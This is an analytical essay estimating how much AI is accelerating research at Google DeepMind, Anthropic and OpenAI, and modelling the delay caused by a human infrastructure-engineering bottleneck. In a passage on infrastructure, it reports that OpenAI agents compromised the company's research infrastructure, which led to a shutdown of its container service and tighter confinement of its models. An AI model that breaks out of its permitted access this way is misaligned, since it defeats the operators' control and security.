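Automating most of the code has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, though by less than a factor of two. Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup, even though AI writes about as much of its code as it does of Anthropic's. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than they used to, but they also have more chips. None of these companies publishes figures on how much infrastructure work is slowing its progress.

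### Google's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report published with the model of the same name in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Although Argon scored above the trend, Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

This was despite AI making 91.3% of the company's code changes by September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add code to the shared codebase) counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core parts.

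Neither percentage measures time. A merge request that took three short messages counts the same as one that took a week of rewriting. If people spent as long as before on the 88.1% and no time on the rest, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast, but they presumably save some time on most changes. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. If a team still writes 9,000 lines a month and AI adds 91,000 more, AI's share is 91% even though the team has saved no time.

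Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in a November 29 interview. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Both accounts can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising steadily. The index does not measure what would have happened without that help. Google also had reason to be cautious in a safety report, where a large speedup might have called for stronger precautions, and to be upbeat in an interview about its new models. The October finding is still the better evidence on speed because it is based on a measured trend.

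### Is Anthropic going twice as fast?

Anthropic has said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). That figure measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

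Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

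Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public and private statements also differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document.

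Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

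METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.3 to 1.7.

These figures cover all progress, including progress from bigger training runs, while AI 2027's progress multiplier covers only software. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress. If AI sped up only algorithmic progress, Anthropic's software would be improving about 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. That is a large speedup, but well short of the fivefold speedup AI 2027 expects from superhuman coders.

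The same essay gives a reason to doubt the higher figures. It estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. By this reasoning, even the twofold coding uplift that Kokotajlo recently estimated would speed up overall progress by much less than a factor of two. If METR is right, AI either speeds up engineering much more than these estimates suggest or helps substantially with other parts of research.

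Most of the acceleration may instead have another cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the standard version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's speedup could be a delayed effect of the training method behind reasoning models.

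This explanation fits the timing, and METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If it fully explained the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should now continue at its new pace. If coding agents are the cause, progress should accelerate further as the agents improve.

A third possibility is that one unusually strong model distorts the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another commenter replotted METR's chart assuming that Anthropic's largest models, the Mythos family, brought a sudden jump. Progress after the jump was still 1.63 times as fast as before it, so the jump could account for part of the apparent doubling but not all of it.

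### More work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mostly measures activity. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

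OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures. Agent running time is especially hard to interpret because an agent can run for hours without producing anything a person would have spent time on.

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), by November agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. In the six months before the September publication, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

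The agents are much less capable if they have to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with an extrapolation from benchmarks. The extrapolation implied that the best AI in early September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. By Naam's ratios, the equivalent was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are, and Anthropic's models may be ahead. But a researcher who needs 80% reliability still has to check far more of the work than benchmark scores suggest.

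### How gains shrink on the way to a finished product

At ordinary software companies, large increases in coding have led to much smaller increases in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

If both figures applied to the same developers, 2.8 times as much coding would have produced 1.3 times as many releases. At that rate, doubling the amount of coding would raise releases by about 19%. Releases are an imperfect measure, since a company may put more improvements into each one without releasing more often. Most software companies don't have to wait for large training runs, so neither scarce AI chips nor cluster engineering can explain most of the gap between the growth in coding and the growth in releases. People still had to decide what to build,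 check it and get it into use.

The same thing seems to be happening in science. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. When ideas become easier to produce, more of them wait to be tested. In an AI company, that would mean more experiments waiting for chips, or for people to launch them.

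### What is holding the labs back?

Scarce compute could explain most of the difference between activity and progress. If OpenAI's agents were as productive per hour as its staff, 3.1 agent days for each human day would mean 4.1 times as much labour. With fixed compute, equal weights and a rho of −0.2, the CES formula would then give research that is 1.9 times faster. But OpenAI's compute has grown, and its agents are probably less productive per hour than its researchers, so the calculation shows only that scarce compute alone could cause a gap of this size.

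Human review and steering have the most direct evidence behind them. Google's 88.1%, OpenAI's interventions and the fact that agents are reliable only on short tasks all suggest that people spend a lot of time on work that AI has nominally taken over. None of the companies has published how many hours this takes, so three rounds of instructions could be a minor interruption or most of an afternoon.

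Research taste is harder to measure. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and people still set the research priorities. Planning doesn't need much text, so its small share is by itself only weak evidence of how much it matters. But that small share is consistent with the failures of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw in agents that had no trouble with the engineering.

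Low-value code probably explains some of the gap too. Once code is nearly free, researchers can reasonably ask for extra tests, charts and tools that they would never have paid a colleague to write. These may save some time later, but they increase measured activity much more than progress.

Infrastructure is the explanation with the most mixed evidence. OpenAI's staff say that agents are good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone. The use of agents to monitor runs also grew noticeably between January and August.

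All this suggests that infrastructure is becoming less of a bottleneck for the typical researcher. The evidence is weaker for the largest runs, because agents probably deal with routine questions first and leave the hardest faults to the support teams. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind now control part of the compute used to develop new Gemini models, so at least one lab trusts them with some of its clusters.

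An incident at OpenAI shows how an infrastructure problem can still hold up research, even at a company with a huge supply of agent labour. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in isolated environments, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows. The engineering work caused only part of the fall, because OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

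In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise in the allocation to other models made up about 85% of the loss. By these figures, total allocation in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by about 2%. Researchers might move chips from large runs to smaller ones in the same way if infrastructure engineers were scarce.

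Anthropic's apparent speedup doesn't rule out an infrastructure bottleneck either, because even a doubling is too small to test for one. If people do 5% of the research work at their old pace, research can go at most 20 times faster under Amdahl's law. A company going twice as fast overall would then be doing everything else 2.1 times faster, or 2.4 times faster if the human infrastructure share were 15%. The differences between these figures and the overall doubling are well within METR's uncertainty. Experiments that wait for engineers could slow progress more than these figures suggest, but we can't tell from the capability index why progress is fast or slow.

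METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. That is mild evidence against an imminent infrastructure problem, because METR's staff had access to non-public data. But a constraint that has little effect at twice the old speed could still become serious at five times the old speed.

### Data that would identify an infrastructure bottleneck

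A company could distinguish between these explanations by recording where each experiment waits, and for what.

| Main constraint | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Chips | Finished experiments wait in a queue while the clusters are full |
| Infrastructure engineers | Finished experiments wait for a person while chips are free or stalled |
| Human review | Code waits for approval before anyone can schedule the experiment |
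| Research taste | Experiments run promptly, but few of the results improve the next model |
| Low-value code | The amount of code grows much faster than the number of useful experiments |

Three measurements would be especially useful for infrastructure. The first is waiting time at each stage, from finished code to launch, from launch to a usable result, and from a fault to the restart. This measurement would have to separate waits for chips from waits for people. The second is the number of large runs each infrastructure engineer looks after, broken down by the size of the run. If that number rises as agents improve, the bottleneck is easing. The third is chip time lost to faults, including the time lost while a job waits for a person to diagnose the problem or approve a restart.

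No leading AI company seems to publish the first two. OpenAI's count of experiments per experimenter is the closest to the second, but it doesn't separate large runs from small ones, or researchers from infrastructure engineers, because OpenAI counts some of the people who build its research infrastructure as researchers. Some figures exist for the third, such as Meta's for Llama 3 and ByteDance's for its training jobs, but they cover particular jobs or clusters rather than a company's whole research programme.

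OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November follow-up, also covers how researchers allocate their time. That could help measure the share of their time spent on infrastructure, though not the delays. A survey would be less reliable than automatic records. When Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, broad questions and framing, and noted that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

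Much of the better data probably exists already. Scheduling software typically records when each job was submitted, started and stopped, and how many chips it used, so a company would mainly need to add the reason for each wait. Publishing the results as percentages would not reveal what the experiments were about or how many chips the company owns, which should avoid most of the commercial concerns Anthropic cited for its redactions.

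## How much does a late-automated infrastructure share change predicted speedups?

If AI took over all of AI research except infrastructure engineering, and humans kept doing that work for one more year, later milestones would arrive roughly four months after their predicted dates. This figure and the others derived below are this reference's own calculations from published equations, not the modelers' forecasts. Other defensible assumptions give a delay of less than one month or more than seven. The delay depends mostly on how long humans keep doing this work and how much of research progress requires large-scale experiments, and less on the share of research work left to humans.

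### The gain in labor

Let s be the share of work that people still do. In the AI Futures Model, s must be a share of coding labor, which is only part of research work. Kwa (2026), a note on coding at Anthropic, assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. The middle estimate for late 2026 is that human infrastructure work makes up 5% of research work, which is 10% of coding labor under this assumption.

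Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. Let s be the share of research time spent on infrastructure work that AI does not yet speed up. If AI does everything else 30 times faster, work that used to take 100 days takes 100 × (s + (1 − s)/30) days. If s is 10%, that is 13 days, or 7.7 times faster.

In the AI Futures Model, where rho is −2, unlimited AI work on every task except infrastructure multiplies coding labor by s^(−1/2) if the number of infrastructure engineers stays the same, where s is the infrastructure share. If all the other coders move to infrastructure and are equally good at it, the multiplier is s^(−3/2).

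| Share still human (s) | Amdahl's law, other work 30 times faster | CES, other staff don't move | CES, all staff move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2 | 4.5 | 89 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 11 |

The gain depends far more on whether freed coders move to infrastructure work than on s. A real company would fall between the last two columns. If s is 10% and a quarter of the freed coders became good infrastructure engineers, 3.25 times as many people would be working on the clusters and the gain would be about 10.

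The Amdahl column falls between the other two because it models one project from start to finish. When AI finishes the coding early, the project and the people on it move straight to the remaining work. A lab with a separate, fully occupied infrastructure team doesn't automatically get that benefit.

### Is a rho of −2 too strict?

Recent data from Anthropic suggest that different kinds of research work might substitute for each other more easily than a rho of −2 implies. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a CES function of coding and everything else to examine what that increase implies about researchers' total output, assuming they divide their time optimally between the two.

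When the two kinds of work are strong complements, faster coding leads researchers to spend less time coding and more on the work that limits their progress. Producing eight times as much code then requires much more than an eightfold speedup per hour, because people spend fewer hours coding. At a rho of −1, AI would have to make coding 23 times faster while coding fell to 17% of researchers' time. Kwa finds it reasonable to assume a smaller speedup and a larger share of time, so rho should be −1 or higher. At −2, by the same formula, coding would have to be about 75 times faster and take up only 5% of researchers' time.

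With a rho of −1 and s = 10%, the speedup would be 10x instead of 3.2x if nobody moved to infrastructure work, and 100x instead of 32x if everyone did.

But the argument depends on counting lines of code. An earlier METR trial with open-source developers suggested, very roughly, that AI use makes code 1.83 times longer. If this holds at Anthropic, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold, and a rho of −2 then implies that coding is about 16 times faster and takes up 14% of the day, which is hard to rule out. The test also compares coding with all other research work, and cluster work could be harder to replace than the average for that work.

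Kwa also considers what happens when AI speeds up some code less than the rest, which is the closest thing to an estimate of how much a lagging part reduces the speedup now. If AI sped up all code equally, the eightfold rise would make researchers about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa then supposes that a tenth of coding time went on high-stakes code, which AI makes only 2.1 times faster, while low-stakes code gets 9.4 times faster. Researchers would then be 2.3 times as productive. Greenblatt's rough rule for overall research speed raises labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45, so with fixed compute the speedup falls by about a tenth, from 1.8 to 1.6. Kwa derives the speedups for the two kinds of code from an assumed relationship between them, not from a measurement.

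### What the extra labor is worth

After the AI Futures Model's penalty for parallel work, the 32-fold gain at s = 10% gets experiments done 2.2 times faster, if experiment compute stays fixed and labor and compute have equal weights.

Equal weights on compute and labor, though convenient, imply that unlimited coders could speed up experiments 88-fold. If the ceiling is instead 20-fold, the middle of the model builders' very wide range, the weights are about 0.63 on compute and 0.37 on labor, and the speedup at s = 10% is 1.8.

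To calculate how much of the predicted speedup is missing, we also need the figure for an AI that does everything. AI 2027 assumes 30 copies of its superhuman coder per engineer, each working 30 times as fast. After the penalty for parallel work, 30 copies count as about 5.5 workers, so the effective labor is 30 × 5.5, or 164 times the original.

| Share still human | Nobody moves, equal weights | Nobody moves, ceiling of 20 | All move, equal weights | All move, ceiling of 20 |
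|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

With a ceiling of 20, superhuman coders speed up experiments by a factor of 4.3, close to the fivefold progress multiplier in AI 2027. The two figures have authors in common, so the match mainly shows that the newer equations reasonably approximate the older guess.

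Even a small human share greatly reduces the speedup. At s = 5%, it falls from 4.3 to 2.1, assuming every coder is successfully retrained. Retraining provides twenty times as many infrastructure engineers, but they still get much less done than AI workers, who are both numerous and 30 times faster. The parallel-work penalty also sharply limits how much a large group working at human speed can add. The loss changes little between 5% and 20%, because most of the possible gain is already gone at 5%.

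These figures assume that every experiment needs the human engineers equally, which exaggerates the problem because single-node experiments mostly don't need them. The figures also count infrastructure work only as labor. If a shortage of engineers also left a tenth of the experiment chips idle, throughput would fall by about another 5%.

At the Automated Coder milestone, by contrast, retraining can make up for nearly all of the missing automation, because the AI workers aren't yet far ahead of a large group of people. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median coding uplift of 32 at this milestone. With a ceiling of 20, experiments would go 1.8 times faster if AI did 32 times as much of every coding task as the staff once did. If people kept a tenth of the tasks and everyone moved to them, the speedup would still be 1.7. If nobody moved, it would be 1.2.

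### A permanent human share in METR's model

METR's simpler model, which Kwa published in February 2026, offers a check from a different direction. It has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and follows the whole period of partial automation year by year. In METR's notation, with one letter changed,

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^k)

S is software efficiency, L is the human workforce, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research work that AI can do. E is the level of effective compute (C × S) at which AI can do half the work, and k sets how quickly f rises after that. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

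The term L/(1 − f) reflects people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. The model allows no substitution between tasks, so this movement is the only source of gain, and even very good AI coders would add nothing if everyone stayed in their old jobs.

Kwa chose ranges for the parameters partly by asking around and partly from other models:

- Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, when AI could do 25% to 50% of research work.
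- Effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI's share to rise from 50% to 73%.
- Labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined returns to labour and compute, which add up to between 0.8 and 1.
- β lies between 0.3 and 1.

The workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the median simulation, AI becomes able to do 99% of research work in 2032. In most simulations, research output (the part of the first equation before S) is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates.

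In this model, a human infrastructure share of s caps f at 1 − s, so the number of people per remaining task can rise at most 20-fold at s = 5%, or tenfold at 10%. The next table comes from a single run with each parameter at the middle of its range. Without a cap, that run reaches 99% automation in early 2033 and a 570-fold increase in research output by the start of 2035, fairly close to METR's results. The last column shows how much longer the company takes to reach the effective compute at which AI could otherwise do 99% of the work.

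| Permanent human share | Research output at the start of 2035 (January 2026 = 1) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 570 | None |
| 5% | 330 | 2 months |
| 10% | 280 | 4 months |
| 20% | 240 | 6 months |

A permanent cap therefore delays progress by only a few months by 2033. In the middle of METR's ranges, ten times the labour multiplies research output by only 1.6. Compute matters much more, and in this run it grows about 900-fold in nine years whether or not anyone automates the clusters. The cap also has no effect until AI could otherwise exceed it, which at s = 10% is early 2029. Similarly, in METR's sensitivity analysis, changing labour's share of the returns barely moved the date of 99% automation.

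The gap keeps widening, though. By 2035, the run with s at 10% has half the research output of the run without a cap and is about ten months behind it. The model leaves out research taste, so it covers the approach to full automation but not the rapid takeoff that AI 2027 describes afterwards. A company whose progress came mainly from AI labour, with few new chips, would lose more to the cap.

### Turning a smaller speedup into a date

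A lower speed does less harm if it is temporary. Suppose AI would speed up research V times if it did everything, but only v times until it learns infrastructure work t years later. During the lag the company makes v × t years' worth of progress, measured at the old human pace. At full speed that progress would have taken v × t/V years. The difference is the delay:

delay = t × (1 − v/V)

Four years of human-pace work should take 0.8 years at a predicted speed of 5. If the company spends the first six months at a speed of 2.5, it does 1.25 years' worth of work, and the remaining 2.75 years' worth takes 0.55 years at full speed. The total is 1.05 years, so the milestone slips by 0.25 years, which matches the formula.

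The delay can never be longer than the lag. If the company reaches its milestone before the lag ends, the formula overstates the delay. AI 2027's step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is an example, since it fits about four years of human-pace work into four months, an average speedup of about 12 times. If human infrastructure work halved that speed throughout, the step would take eight months. That is a large relative error, but it would move the date by only four months.

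Research taste mostly cancels out of the formula, because in the AI Futures Model it multiplies the speed of research with or without the missing automation. In that model, progress can also keep accelerating through better taste alone. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that this happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings. Even then, once an infrastructure lag ended, the company would follow roughly the forecast path, but later, and chips bought during the lag would let it catch up a little.

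When infrastructure work is automated later than the rest of AI research, the resulting delay gets closer to the full length of that lag as the predicted speedup rises. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that AI able to do all AI research would at first make software progress 8 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. If relying on people to run the clusters limited progress to 2 times the 2020 to 2024 pace for a year, the delay would be nine months at the median estimate and more than eleven months at the top of the range. There would be no delay at the bottom of the range, because something else would already be limiting research to that speed.

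The length of the lag also depends on the speed of research. AI has to learn infrastructure work through better models, better training, or both, and AI that already does everything else can speed that up. If learning it would take three years of progress at the human pace, a company moving three times faster would need one year. A lag that looks long by today's standards could therefore be short once AI has sped up research, unless it comes from something that faster research doesn't shorten, such as a company's reluctance to let an agent restart an expensive run without approval.

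### What drives the result

The four-month estimate at the start combines middle values for six assumptions. People keep 10% of coding labor, half of the freed coders become good infrastructure engineers, and rho between coding tasks is −2. Unlimited coders could speed up experiments 20-fold, and the lag lasts a year. Half of all progress depends on large experiments, while the other half proceeds at the full predicted speedup of 4.3.

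Under these assumptions, the half that depends on large experiments goes 1.6 times faster than it would without AI. The average of 1.6 and 4.3 is 3.0, so the company loses 31% of a year's predicted progress, or 3.7 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lag | 3 months to 2 years | 0.9 to 7.4 |
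| Share of progress that depends on large experiments | 10% to 100% | 0.7 to 7.4 |
| Speedup of experiments with unlimited coders | 2 to 201 | 1.3 to 4.8 |
| Share of coding labor still human | 2% to 30% | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Substitution between coding tasks | Rho of −1 to none at all | 3.3 to 4.1 |
| Freed coders who retrain successfully | All to none | 3.5 to 4.3 |

The first two rows matter most and have the least evidence. The delay would be nearly 15 months with a two-year lag and all progress dependent on large experiments, but less than a week with a three-month lag and only a tenth of progress dependent on them.

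Varying the human share from 1% to 15% of research work changes the result by less than a month and a half. A more precise staff survey would therefore improve a forecast much less than finding out how much researchers can learn from small runs.

When limited compute puts a low ceiling on what coders can achieve, the infrastructure lag reduces the speedup less, because chips would have held research back anyway. A higher rho for labour and compute means that compute limits research less. With equal weights and all staff moved to the tenth of the work that humans still do, raising this rho from −0.2 to 0, the two ends of Forethought's preferred range, changes the speed during the lag only from 2.2 to 2.4, while the predicted speed without a lag rises from 6.9 to 12.8.

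The calculation treats progress from small and large experiments as separate amounts that add up. If each advance instead required a test on one machine and then a large run, the slower stage would hold up the faster one, as in Amdahl's law. The average speed would then be 2.4 instead of 3.0, and the delay would be 5.4 months.

Retraining is at the bottom of the table only because the comparison is with superhuman coders, whose speed no number of retrained people could match. Retraining matters much more for a company that has just reached the Automated Coder milestone. In the example with an uplift of 32, again assuming that half of progress depends on large experiments, a one-year lag sets the company back about nine days if everyone moves to the clusters and almost two months if nobody does.
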